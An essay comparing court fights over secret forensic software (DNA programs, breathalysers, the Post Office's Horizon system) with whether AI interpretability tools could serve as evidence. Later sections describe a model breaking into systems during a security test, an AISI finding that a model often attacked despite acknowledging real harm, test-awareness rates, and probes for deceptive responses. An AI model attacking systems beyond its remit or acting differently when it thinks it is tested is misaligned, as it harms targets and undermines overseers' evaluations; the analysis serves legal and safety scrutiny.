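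In June 2026 the state's Supreme Court applied the same approach to facial recognition in *State of New Jersey v. Tybear Miles*, in an opinion by Fasciale (2026), who had also written the opinion in Pickett's case. The court couldn't yet decide whether the defendant needed the source code, because the record had too little information about the software and the defendant didn't yet know himself. However, Lesley (2026) explains in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* that the state must disclose that it used facial recognition and how. Without that disclosure, a defendant who doesn't know that investigators used a tool can hardly show that he needs its code.

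Defendants can win a request for information and still not receive it. In 2023, New Jersey judges ordered prosecutors to give another defendant, Arteaga, detailed information about a facial recognition match. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors said they couldn't, largely because the match had been made in another state, outside the court's jurisdiction. By the time he won the order, Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial.

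### Testing the program or reading its code

Perlin argues in Forensic Magazine that nobody should spend years reading code when they can run the program on data. He has a product to protect, but the argument has merit. Testing covers the whole program as people use it, including interactions between parts that someone reading the code might miss. It also shows whether a fault changes the answer, which a reviewer might not learn even after finding a hundred pieces of untidy code.

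Lemieux largely agreed. Testing on samples with known contributors had uncovered every coding error found in STRmix so far, and an international commission of forensic geneticists had advised in 2016 that source code review wouldn't be a useful way for courts to establish facts. It also said that developers should make the code available if a court asked for it, with safeguards for their commercial interests.

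Testing has limits too. Computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews told the New Jersey Appellate Division that a program like TrueAllele can be right on every sample in a study and wrong on a slightly different one. Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and justice, added that the version used on Pickett's samples came out after all the validation studies. Testing one version provides some evidence about the next, but changing the code can introduce new errors.

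In 2016, a presidential advisory council on science recommended that independent researchers check whether the statistical method is valid and whether the software carries it out correctly. If researchers can either run the program on known samples or read its code, but not both, running it seems more valuable. But this supports keeping the code secret only if the supplier lets outsiders run the program. Anderson's lawyers could run TrueAllele on new samples, but outsiders cannot do the same with the NLA that Anthropic trained on Claude Opus 4.6.

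### Should trade secrets be privileged in criminal cases?

In a 2021 article for the Brookings Institution, the law professor Rebecca Wexler called for an end to the trade-secret privilege that lets companies selling forensic algorithms withhold relevant evidence. Representative Mark Takano introduced bills with similar rules in 2019 and 2021. The 2021 bill would have abolished the privilege for relevant evidence in federal criminal cases and guaranteed defendants access to the source code of forensic software.

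The best argument for this position is that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing commercial information, and a defendant's expert isn't a competitor. A court can also forbid her to work for one or to share what she sees. Courts already handle valuable source code this way in civil lawsuits. The New Jersey Appellate Division noted that a model order for patent cases in northern California, where some of the world's most expensive technology disputes are heard, lets experts print parts of the code and includes no automatic fine. It would be odd to give a person facing prison less access than a company suing over a patent.

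Perlin replies that his company has at least ten rivals who would find its code valuable. Without protection, companies might invest less in useful forensic tools. In Foley, the judges reasoned that nobody could market TrueAllele if it were available for free. But disclosing the code to one expert under a court order wouldn't stop the company from marketing the program, since the expert couldn't sell it or give it away.

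Siems and colleagues add that the usual buyers of forensic software, police and crime laboratories, want tools that courts will admit, and each favourable ruling makes the next one easier to win. A rival who saw TrueAllele's code would still lack its record of being admitted in court, so TrueAllele's maker would keep much of its advantage. The buyers are also rewarded directly for solving crimes and convicting people, but only indirectly, if at all, for avoiding wrongful convictions. They may not demand the checks that the public would want, and secrecy makes it harder for defendants to run those checks themselves.

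## What happened when outsiders examined forensic software?

Both sides in these disputes predict what an examiner would find in the code, and in a few cases an examiner has looked or a fault has come out some other way. In DNA programs, outsiders have found errors that the supplier's validation missed, but most of those errors changed few results, and some reviews found no errors. Faults in a British accounting system did far more damage.

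### A change made after validation

New York City's crime laboratory wrote its own genotyping program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 cases from 2011. Although the laboratory is a public body, it called the source code proprietary and refused to show it to defendants. In 2016, in a gun case, United States v. Johnson, Judge Valerie Caproni became the first judge to order the laboratory to hand over the code. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, her order barred the defence's lawyers and experts from discussing it. She lifted that restriction the next year at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code.

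The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, had found a function that discarded data. For each locus, it added up how common the alleles in the mixture were in the population. If the total reached 97% in any of four population groups, the program ignored that locus. A locus where the mixture contains nearly every common allele can't distinguish most people from one another, but it can still provide evidence that someone didn't contribute, if they carry an allele that isn't in the mixture. When the alleles in the mixture make up exactly 97% of those in the population, this is true of about 6% of people (1 − 0.97²).

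The laboratory had added the function to get around a problem in the program's mathematics that it noticed soon after casework began in April 2011. It took FST offline, rewrote parts of it, ran what it called a performance check and resumed casework that summer. It didn't repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved the program. A laboratory official later swore that the change hadn't affected the methodology.

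Once the code was public, outsiders could test that claim. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran FST on the laboratory's own 439 validation mixtures, with and without the function (*The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, 2019). The function discarded data from 104 of the mixtures, or 23.7%. It also changed the verbal label on the evidence, such as "moderate" or "strong" support, in 36 of the 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed to the mixture.

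The team also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who hadn't contributed to them, making 28,000 comparisons. With the function, five comparisons changed from correct exclusions to false inclusions, and about as many changed the other way. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results towards including innocent people, but their table of labels only partly supports this. The false inclusions were stronger with the function, with nine likelihood ratios above 10 instead of five. But there were 23 false inclusions both with and without it, and more labels moved towards exclusion than towards inclusion.

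The researchers called the number of affected samples modest and found no sign that the laboratory meant to disadvantage defendants. The laboratory, which had already replaced FST, stood by the program and said its critics had misunderstood the code. A state judge had excluded FST results from two cases in 2014, before any outsider had seen the code. In the week of Caproni's ruling, he excluded them from two more because he still doubted that FST was scientifically accepted and no other laboratory had adopted it. The review exposed an undisclosed change, but it is hard to identify a verdict that the review altered.

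### Faults that users found

New York replaced FST with STRmix, whose errors became known without a court order. A laboratory found the first error while repeating calculations by hand. STRmix's developers say a formula counted the suspect's alleles twice under certain conditions. The effect was tiny. The second error, which became public in 2015, was more serious. Queensland's health department, which used the program, had raised a case with the developers in December 2014, and they issued a fix within a week.

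The fault affected only some mixtures that analysts had assigned to three or four people, and assuming too many contributors could trigger it. STRmix (2016) reports that South Australia's laboratory searched about 17,000 calculations and found 15 that met the conditions for the fault. All 15 moved in the defendant's favour when the laboratory recalculated them, and it reissued five statements. The largest change in those statements was a likelihood ratio that fell from about 12.6 million to about 500,000. New Zealand's laboratory flagged seven of about 3,700 profiles and reissued no statements. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* reports that STRmix bugs affected 60 Australian cases, so most of them were presumably in Queensland.

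The supplier says it knows of no false inclusions from this fault. In STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, it also concedes that its developers had never specifically tested the circumstances that trigger the fault, because they thought them so unlikely. By May 2024 the list had grown to fifteen faults that affect the likelihood ratio. Most are minor, and the company deserves credit for publishing them. The other DNA programs' suppliers don't have to publish such a list, so a rival with a shorter list, or none, doesn't necessarily have fewer bugs.

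Users could find these faults without the source code because the supplier had published its formulas and the program prints diagnostic figures with each result. They still needed a copy of the program, real cases to run through it and enough skill to notice that an answer looked wrong.

### The third breath sample

In State v. Chun, the New Jersey Supreme Court decided whether prosecutors could rely on the Alcotest, a machine that measures alcohol in a driver's breath. The court appointed a retired judge to examine the machine. Its manufacturer, Draeger, at first refused to show anyone the source code, so the judge could rely only on black-box tests, in which a tester feeds the machine samples of known alcohol concentration and checks the readings. He found it reliable, subject to conditions.

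In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, Hoens (2008) explains that the court sent the case back for a code review because the defendants' constitutional rights were at stake and Draeger had by then joined the case. Hoens also acknowledges considerable force in the argument that a machine's inner workings matter little if it keeps giving the right answer. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun* (2007) ordered the review and required the defendants to pay for their analysis.

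The review found an error. The Alcotest measures each breath with both infrared light and a fuel cell. If the results from the first two breaths are too far apart, the driver gives a third, which makes six readings. The programmer had set aside room for only four, so the program lost the second fuel-cell reading. If that reading was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

For example, suppose the first breath gives readings of 0.095 and 0.096, the second 0.081 and 0.079, and the third 0.082 and 0.083. The second and third breaths agree closely enough to count. The machine should take the lowest reading, 0.079, drop the third decimal place and report 0.07, which is below the 0.08 limit. Instead, it would skip that reading and report 0.08.

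Draeger's own expert found the error, and its programmer admitted making it, but only after the court had ordered the review. Hoens estimates that up to 5% of drivers would ordinarily need a third breath, though not all of their results would be wrong. The court ordered the state to recalculate every three-breath result with a corrective formula rather than throw out the tests, because the Alcotest prints all six readings and nobody had shown that the readings themselves were wrong.

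The review also found that a feature meant to shut the machine down after a catastrophic error had been switched off. The court ordered the state to have it restored, but found no evidence that its absence could produce a false reading. A defence expert claimed to have found thousands of other programming errors. The court treated these as matters of style or theory, and held that the Alcotest was reliable enough to use once the state met its conditions.

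In 2013, lawyers for 20 people charged with drunk driving argued that New Jersey hadn't made the court-ordered changes to its Alcotest software. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reports that the court rejected the challenge. In a later failure unrelated to the code, the man who calibrated some of the machines didn't use the required type of thermometer. An expert estimated that an error of one degree Celsius could shift a result by 7%. Courthouse News reports that the court threw out a woman's conviction because of the calibration failure.

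New Jersey then bought a newer model, and a challenge to it reached the same court in 2023. New Jersey Courts' *Notice and Order* (2025) describes more than two years of delay, caused mostly by arguments over who would pay for the defence's experts. The court refused to make the state pay, the public defender's office found the defendant ineligible for help, and she eventually withdrew. A lack of funding, rather than secrecy, had prevented the examination, and the court dismissed the case in December 2025 without deciding whether the new machine was reliable.

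### Horizon

Britain's Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, to record how much cash and stock each branch should have. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

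English law made these cases hard to defend. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, leaving courts with an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence otherwise. Defendants therefore had to produce some sign of a fault, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records.

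The first outside examination was fairly reassuring. In 2013 Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm hired by the Post Office, described two defects that had affected 76 branches, but said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. A much deeper examination followed when more than 500 subpostmasters sued. Their expert and the Post Office's expert worked largely from Fujitsu's internal records of known errors and support calls. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the version of Horizon used until 2010 was "not remotely robust", and that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch data remotely, which the Post Office had denied.

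This examination led to the Court of Appeal quashing 39 convictions in April 2021 and Parliament quashing most of the others by statute in 2024. The presumption has been slower to change. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence in January 2025, and the presumption was still in force when the call closed that April. The ministry suggested that a new rule should not cover breathalyser readouts, which seems hard to reconcile with what reviewers found in the Alcotest.

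### A review that reported nothing

Outsiders have also read TrueAllele's code. In United States v. Ellis, prosecutors relied on a TrueAllele likelihood ratio of 21.4 trillion for DNA on a handgun. A federal judge ordered access to the code in 2021. The Markup reports that the defence was at first offered a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes, and later won a copy that its experts could run.

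Adams and Matthews (2021), in *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews*, had told the judge that they needed both to read TrueAllele's source code and to run the program. They compared reading the code to seeing a house's blueprints, and running the program to walking through the house. They wanted to use software that checks code automatically and lets a reviewer pause the program at each step. According to research they cited, effective code review proceeds at about 200 lines an hour. At that rate, one person could review TrueAllele's 170,000 lines in about five months, far less than the eight and a half years its inventor had estimated.

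Ellis pleaded guilty, so the experts' findings were never tested at trial. At Hunter Anderson's hearing, one of those experts did not name a specific fault, and Bove took this as a further reason to refuse Anderson the code.

The expert's silence is some evidence in TrueAllele's favour, because someone working for the defence had a strong reason to mention a serious bug. But it is weaker evidence than a published review that found nothing, because the expert got less access than he wanted and was still bound by the protective order in Ellis. Bove points out that Anderson's lawyers never asked for relief from that order. If they had obtained it and still named no fault, the silence would be stronger evidence. The defence's concession about STRmix's code in the Caneiro case is better evidence of this kind.

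Adams and Matthews also mention a change log for one part of TrueAllele in which the word "bug" appears 101 times. The log shows that the developers had found and fixed many faults that outsiders didn't know about. The number isn't a count of errors in casework. Some entries may repeat the same bug, and Adams accepted that not all of them seemed to have much effect.

### When two programs disagree

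People who can't see inside a program can still compare its results with another program's. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2016 murder case against Oral Hillary in New York State, in which two leading programs gave different results for the same DNA sample. STRmix's result supported the prosecution, but TrueAllele's didn't. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory hadn't validated the program for its own use, and later acquitted Hillary.

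In a federal case that William Thompson described in 2023, STRmix and TrueAllele both favoured the defendant, but to very different degrees. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times more likely if he hadn't contributed DNA, while TrueAllele's figure was at least 1.2 million. Cybergenetics, TrueAllele's maker, replied that the programs had received very different amounts of data, and that STRmix's results favoured the defendant more strongly when it received more. If so, much of the gap came from decisions people made before either program ran. This is a fair defence of TrueAllele's code, but it is less reassuring about the evidence, because a jury would normally hear only one of the two numbers.

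A disagreement also doesn't show which program is wrong. Finding out requires running both on many samples with known contributors, and few such samples are public. The lack of public data is the complaint that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept in the final version of its review, in December 2024. The programs may be reliable, but outsiders can't check how reliable they are.

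An outsider needs the result for each sample, along with what went into it, because an overall error rate wouldn't show how performance varies from sample to sample. NIST's 2021 draft listed more than 20 factors that affect how well the programs work, including the number of contributors, the amount of DNA and whether any contributors are related. Even if each of 20 factors had only two possible values, there would be more than a million combinations. For FST, the laboratory handed over its validation data only after litigation, and on paper, so the defence team had to scan the pages and transcribe part of them.

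### Testing designed around one case

Abebe and colleagues propose that the defence choose the tests. A program that is right about 99% of DNA mixtures may be wrong about every mixture like the defendant's, and a general validation study could easily fail to show this.

The defence would start from a collection of samples with known answers. It would then pick out groups that resemble the evidence. If the sample from the gun came from two people and contained 100 to 200 picograms of DNA, one group might be all two-person mixtures with that much DNA, and another might be all two-person mixtures that a laboratory had processed on the same make of equipment. Finally, the defence would choose a measure and a pass mark, such as the highest acceptable rate of false inclusions. If *F* is the set of groups, the rule is:

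the program passes only if it meets the standard on every group *Q* in *F*

Good average performance doesn't make up for failure on one relevant group. If a group is too small for a confident estimate, the program counts as failing on that group too. Abebe and colleagues argue that a lack of suitable data may be evidence that nobody has validated the program for such a case.

This last rule is demanding. If only 40 known samples closely resemble the evidence and the program makes no errors on them, its true error rate could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. Requiring a closer match leaves fewer samples, so a determined defence lawyer could make almost any program fail. She could also test the program on many groups of samples. If a sound program has a 5% chance of failing on each of 20 independent groups, it will fail on at least one of them 64% of the time. Abebe and colleagues recognise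 that the defence could be too adversarial. They expect prosecutors to object to unreasonable choices, but their framework doesn't settle what happens when they do.

Even so, the proposal improves on a general error rate because it would measure how the program performs on evidence like that in dispute. But it requires a copy of the program, and some vendors refuse to license theirs to academic researchers. Representative Takano's three bills on defence access, each called the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, would also have set up a testing programme at NIST. He introduced the third in 2024, but none became law.

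### Reading the code and running the program

The Alcotest error is the clearest case of a fault that black-box testing is likely to miss. Testers use air with a steady alcohol concentration, which seldom produces two samples that disagree enough to require a third, so the machine could give thousands of correct results without running the faulty code. A programmer who sees the code put six readings into a space for four can find the error without testing the machine, and can say exactly when it will occur. New Jersey needed to know when it occurs to decide which old results to recalculate.

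Testing of any kind can miss rare faults. The conditions for the second STRmix fault occurred in about 15 of 17,000 calculations in South Australia. If test samples triggered it equally often, a study of 439 samples, the number in FST's study, would miss it about 68% of the time. Even if the fault did occur, researchers might not notice it, because a likelihood ratio of 12.6 million looks just as correct as one of 500,000 when the suspect really contributed DNA.

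Outsiders can make testing more sensitive by programming the published method themselves and comparing their results with the software's. The hand calculation that exposed the first STRmix fault did this on a small scale. Such a comparison would probably have exposed FST's hidden function too, since that function discarded data from nearly a quarter of the validation mixtures. But the outsiders would have needed a copy of FST, which the laboratory also refused to provide.

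The code alone was enough for Adams to show that FST could discard evidence helpful to a defendant, but showing how often this mattered took thousands of comparisons on a running copy. Code can also implement a poor statistical model without error. Neither reading the code nor testing a running copy would have caught the wrong thermometer, because that fault was in how people used the machine.

An examination covers only the version the examiner received. FST changed after its validation study. STRmix's programmers fixed one fault, then accidentally reintroduced it in later versions while making the code more efficient.

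Whether anyone can correct a program's old results also depends on what it recorded. The Alcotest printed its six readings, so a court could correct the answer years later. FST's reports didn't show when the program had ignored a locus, so defendants couldn't tell that this had affected them. Anthropic's 43% figure for test awareness in Mythos 5.2 is more like an FST report, because if someone later found a fault in the tools behind it, readers of the system card couldn't correct the figure without the readings and scores for each transcript.

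## Would interpretability evidence pass a Daubert-style test?

Suppose a model breaks into a company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The company sues the developer, and the case depends partly on whether the model took its target for a simulation. One of the developer's own researchers testifies that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produced explanations of the model's activations, and that these explanations repeatedly mentioned a simulated network. The company's lawyers can't get access to the NLA, the activations or the model. Because an expert is presenting the evidence, a federal judge would apply Rule 702 and the five Daubert factors, as the Third Circuit did with TrueAllele's DNA result in Anderson.

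The judge would probably be right to exclude the reading. The DNA evidence in Anderson had some of the same weaknesses, including secret code and studies co-written by the tool's inventor. But the company's lawyers could not test anything, whereas Anderson's lawyers could have tested the program.

### Testing a claim about what a model believed

A laboratory can test TrueAllele on mixtures of DNA from known people, but nobody can look up what a model believed about its target. A researcher could partly test the NLA by stating in some prompts that the target is real and in others that it is simulated, then checking whether the NLA's explanations change to match. But the model may not believe the prompt, and the explanations may only repeat it.

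Networks with known workings make better test cases. Lan and colleagues recommend Tracr, which compiles a known program into a network, and InterpBench, a set of 86 partly artificial networks with known circuits. They want a method to recover these known mechanisms before anyone applies it to an opaque model. Such networks are the closest equivalent to a lab mixture of known DNA. But the lab mixture contains the same substance as a DNA sample from a gun, whereas a compiled network is far simpler than Claude and may work quite differently.

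When researchers don't know the mechanism, they usually test an explanation by changing the component they think is responsible and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that passing such a test doesn't show that the explanation is right, because a wrong explanation may predict the same change. They cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which adjusting what looked like the right direction in a model's activations had the expected effect. Adjusting a second direction, perpendicular to the first, had the same effect, so the test couldn't show that the model relied on the first.

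Lin and Liu also examined ten prominent interpretability papers. None contained a test that could have shown its causal claim to be false, though three had partial checks. Courts look for this kind of test under the first Daubert factor. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole field.

The developer in the lawsuit could turn its claim into a prediction about behaviour. If the model attacked only because it believed the target was a simulation, it should stop when the target is clearly real. AISI ran a similar experiment on Mythos 5 and found that the model often attacked even when it answered, on direct questioning, that real people would be harmed. An experiment like this doesn't need the NLA, and a court could assess it much more easily than the NLA reading.

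### Secret code and tools that nobody else can run

The secrecy in Anderson was of a different kind from the secrecy around most closed interpretability tools:

| Tool | Can the other side read the code? | Can it run the tool on new cases? | Can it try rival tools on the same data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueAllele, as offered to Anderson | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's NLAs for open models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
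| Anthropic's NLA for Claude | Training code only | No | No |
| An unpublished in-house probe | No | No | No |

Claude's situation is nearly the reverse of Anderson's. Outsiders can read how Anthropic trains an NLA, but they can't run the one it trained for Claude.

This is the worse position, because reading a learned tool's code reveals less. TrueAllele's programmers wrote down a statistical method, and a reviewer can check whether the 170,000 lines carry it out. An NLA learns during training how to turn an activation into a sentence, and that procedure is stored in billions of weights, with no written method to check them against. Draeger's expert could see in the code that the Alcotest's programmer had put six readings into a space for four. An expert with all of an NLA's weights would find no such line and would have to run the tool to learn much about its mistakes.

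The New Jersey judges' argument for reading source code in Pickett's case is therefore much weaker for an NLA. In Anderson, the Third Circuit reasoned that the defence didn't need the code because it could test the program. With a closed NLA, that reasoning should favour the party seeking access, because that party can't test it.

Outsiders also could not check a finding about a closed model by running a rival tool, because only the developer has the activations needed to run one. Cybergenetics, by contrast, could compare TrueAllele with five other programs because all six could use the same laboratory data.

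### An error rate for which model?

Human DNA works the same way in Virginia and Pennsylvania, so a court can use the false-positive rate of a laboratory in one state to help judge a laboratory in the other. Error rates carry over less well between AI models, because developers build an NLA from copies of its target model and so need a new NLA for each new model. An error rate measured on last year's model therefore comes from a different NLA as well as a different model.

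A court would need to know how well a tool works on the model in dispute, which published rates may not show. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites an experiment in which linear probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, an alarm would multiply the odds that a response is deceptive by at least 95, but the responses came from staged scenarios. Small differences between models can also matter a lot. When Szablewski and colleagues used different training methods to give small models the same quirks, one tool's success rate fell from 41% to 16%.

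It is better to measure a tool's error rate again for each release, by planting known flaws in copies of the new model, than to rely on the tool's record with earlier models. If a tool has worked on five models out of five, the share of models on which it works could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Thousands of transcripts from each model wouldn't narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about how models differ. The calculation also assumes that the sixth model resembles the first five, but developers build new models to be different.

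The most relevant figure for the claim in the lawsuit is how often the NLA's statements are true. Anthropic has this figure for the Opus 4.6 NLA, but only for statements about the text, which a judge can read directly, while the dispute is about how the model interpreted the text.

Rule 702 also requires the expert to apply the method reliably to the facts of the case. Yoo found that an AI auditor cited 93% of the sparse autoencoder labels it received about a passage, and 96% when the labels came from a different passage. Yoo also looked for places in the target model where changing the activations changed the answer. One of the two tasks had none, and the other had a few that disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt. A label can therefore come from the right case and read well, but have little to do with why the model gave its answer.

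### Checklists, grades and tiers

The government in Anderson could cite published guidelines and a joint standard for DNA software. Interpretability researchers have no guidelines or standard of comparable authority, but two proposals from 2026 suggest what a standard might contain.

Lan and colleagues made theirs in June. They illustrate it with an imaginary study of a model that reads patients' descriptions and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. The researchers replace the symptoms in a description with milder ones, which makes the model drop the urgent label. They then restore the original activations one component at a time. If the probability of "urgent" goes back up, they conclude that the component helps the model recognise heart attacks.

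The auditors in the example check the data, repeat the experiment and get similar results. Then they find a serious mistake in how the study measured success. Suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 20%, "non-urgent" 10% and all other words 70%. After the researchers restore a component, the figures are 30%, 30% and 40%. The probability of "urgent" has risen, so the component looks important. But the model used to favour "urgent" by two to one and now favours neither. Lan and colleagues recommend the logit difference, which compares the two answers directly:

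logit difference = ln(probability of "urgent" / probability of "non-urgent")

It falls from 0.69 to 0, so restoring this component made the model worse at telling the two apart. The auditors conclude that hospitals can't rely on the study yet. They could find the mistake only because they had the model, code, random seeds and test data, which they collected in the second of nine steps. A supplier of a closed tool could stop the audit at that step by withholding them.

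The proposal also includes an automated checklist, in which a language model reads a written explanation and marks whether it contains evidence on ten points, such as whether the circuit is sufficient for the task and whether the researchers compared it with a random baseline. A sample explanation of the Mary-and-John task passes eight. It fails the two on whether the circuit stays the same with other random seeds and whether the researchers explored ties when they removed components. Because the checker reads only the write-up, a supplier could pass by describing tests it never ran.

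Lan and colleagues sketch grades from A to E for one kind of claim, that a circuit contains nothing unnecessary, with cut-offs from a score of 0.95 down to 0.60. Such a grade could be useful, but it wouldn't show which of several perfect circuits to believe, and Méloux and colleagues found 85 of them in one toy network. Lan and colleagues want people to try out and refine an audit system before anyone trusts it.

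Sanchez and Yu (2026) made the other proposal, a framework called TRUST, in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*. It grades a method on five tiers, which are meant to demand progressively stronger evidence:

1. The model is accurate, the explanation matches how it works, and the information is useful for the task.
2. Independent experts have reviewed the explanations, ideally without knowing which are real and which are controls.
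3. The explanations stay stable under small changes and mean the same thing to different readers.
4. The method works beyond its original setting, on at least dozens of varied tasks.
5. Someone has acted on an explanation, and a new experiment has confirmed it.

Sanchez and Yu scored four methods as robust, partial or unaddressed on each tier. The best was iterative random forests, an algorithm built on decision trees. It identified five genes or gene combinations that might affect a heart disease, and laboratory experiments confirmed four of them. No method scored better than partial on Tier 4, which a court would use to judge whether an error rate carries over to a new model. Yu helped develop all four methods, so the scores aren't independent, though the low ones suggest that the scoring was fairly candid.

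One method in the comparison, which suggests what different brain regions respond to, was only partial on the first four tiers but robust on the fifth. NLAs might have a similar profile. Their explanations vary from run to run, but one led Anthropic to the faulty training data behind the Russian answers. Once someone has confirmed a lead like this, a court can treat the confirmation, rather than the NLA's explanation, as the evidence.

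### Peer review and self-publication

Peer review might be the easiest factor to satisfy. Eight peer-reviewed studies were enough in Anderson, although TrueAllele's inventor had co-written seven of them. The Supreme Court also said in Daubert that publication isn't essential.

Companies publish some of their most influential interpretability research without outside review, though it is hard to say how much of their research this covers. Two of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's sample appeared in Anthropic's own outlet, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Developers also publish their own system cards, which contain many of the claims that matter to regulators. A judge should therefore ask who reviewed the particular reading, since a reviewed paper about a method is little evidence that a company used it properly on a new model.

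Journals and conferences could ask more of authors who make causal claims. Lin and Liu want these authors to list the assumptions behind their claims, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. None of the ten papers in their first sample had a section that did this. They report the same result for a second sample of 30, but its coders worked from titles and abstracts, which wouldn't be expected to include such a section.

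### Whose acceptance counts?

In Anderson, the court considered whether forensic geneticists accepted TrueAllele, and it set aside software engineers' doubts. A judge who defined the field as narrowly for an NLA would ask whether interpretability researchers accept it. They have some interest in courts taking their work seriously, but many are cautious about it. Seth and Sankarapu think outsiders will need internal evidence to verify that a model has no hidden objectives, but they describe interpretability as "not yet mature enough to close that gap on its own". Lindsey, at Anthropic, doesn't consider the company's text-producing tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

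Acceptance also depends on what the tool is used for. Researchers widely use probes to show that activations contain some piece of information, but they don't generally accept that this shows the model uses it. NLAs have some support as a source of leads, but support for using one in court to prove a model's state of mind would be much harder to find. A court in a state that still follows Frye could exclude the reading for that lack of acceptance alone. TrueAllele had a record of more than 25 years by the time of Anderson, while Anthropic first described NLAs publicly in May 2026.

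Defining the relevant field more broadly probably wouldn't help the developer. Sanchez and Yu, who approach the subject from statistics, warn that a fragile method is worse than useless because it creates a false sense of security.

### Proposed Rule 707

The developer in the lawsuit might try to avoid these questions by submitting a printout of the NLA's explanations without an expert witness. Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover that, so in 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft of a new rule, Rule 707, to cover it. Under the draft, machine output offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements whenever the same opinion from a human expert would.

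The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafted the rule, revised it in May after public comment. Its members include Valerie Caproni, the judge who unsealed the code of New York's DNA program. The revised rule covers artificial intelligence rather than all "machine-generated" evidence and requires advance notice to the other side. It also requires an expert to explain how the system produced the result, except in unusual cases where other proof is good enough.

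The draft note accompanying the rule bears more directly on closed tools. The committee expects judges to ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Judges would also ask whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether those bodies and the opposing party have access to it, for example through research licences. An NLA for Claude would do badly on access, even though Anthropic has published the method.

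The committee also considers AI systems whose results nobody can explain. In most such cases, it advises judges to find that the party offering the evidence hasn't shown the method to be reliable. That party can still succeed if an expert explains how the system was trained and validation studies show a low error rate. This seems a sensible compromise, because people rely on many things they can't explain once they have seen them work. NLA evidence could be admitted only this way, and the published results don't yet show a low error rate. In Anthropic's auditing game, agents with an NLA found the root cause at most 15% of the time.

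Most commenters thought the original wording was too broad. The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), which represents trial lawyers, warned that parties would start fighting over evidence that courts now admit routinely. The law firm Proskauer gives geolocation data and surveillance footage as examples. The revision partly addresses this, but it defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, which could include a spam filter.

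The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) feared that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence, presumably because the rule provides a way to admit machine output without an expert. The committee's preference for an expert partly addresses that concern. According to Proskauer, other critics expected the cost of technical experts to favour richer parties.

The Justice Department opposed the rule from the start because it thought Rule 702 was enough and the problem was speculative. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts already see AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department seems right about interpretability evidence for now, since a jury could hardly understand an NLA's output without an expert.

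The advisory committee decided in May not to seek comment on the revised text yet. In June the Standing Committee, which oversees it, also took no action. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. LexVisio (2026) reports that the advisory committee scheduled a session with technical experts for 15 October, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* includes whether the rule is needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Judges can still ask an expert the note's questions under Rule 702, but they are not required to.

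### Should regulators ask for courtroom proof?

A regulator might object that the Daubert comparison is irrelevant. A court decides what happened in one past case, and it keeps weak evidence from jurors who might overrate it. Regulators have to act before the harm occurs, have specialist staff, and can revise a decision a month later.

The objection is right about how much proof to require. Suppose delaying a release causes a loss of *C* and would prevent a possible harm of size *H*. Delay is worthwhile if the probability of the harm is greater than *C*/*H*. If the harm is 25 times as large as the loss from delay, the threshold is 4%, far below the "more likely than not" standard of a civil trial.

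Suppose a tool catches 15% of real flaws and wrongly flags 3% of sound models, and that a flaw would lead to the harm. If the regulator initially puts the chance of a flaw at 1%, an alarm raises her estimate to about 4.8%, which is enough to justify a delay but far too low for a civil court. If she starts at 10%, a clean result lowers her estimate only to 8.9%, and she should still delay. So a regulator can reasonably act on evidence of danger that a court would exclude, while refusing to clear a model on a clean result from the same tool.

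Regulators should limit how freely they act on alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent checks, each with a 3% false-alarm rate, about 46% of sound models will trigger at least one alarm. Blocking every such model would do a lot of damage. A short delay for further tests would usually make more sense, especially if the alarm points to a transcript or a batch of data that someone can check.

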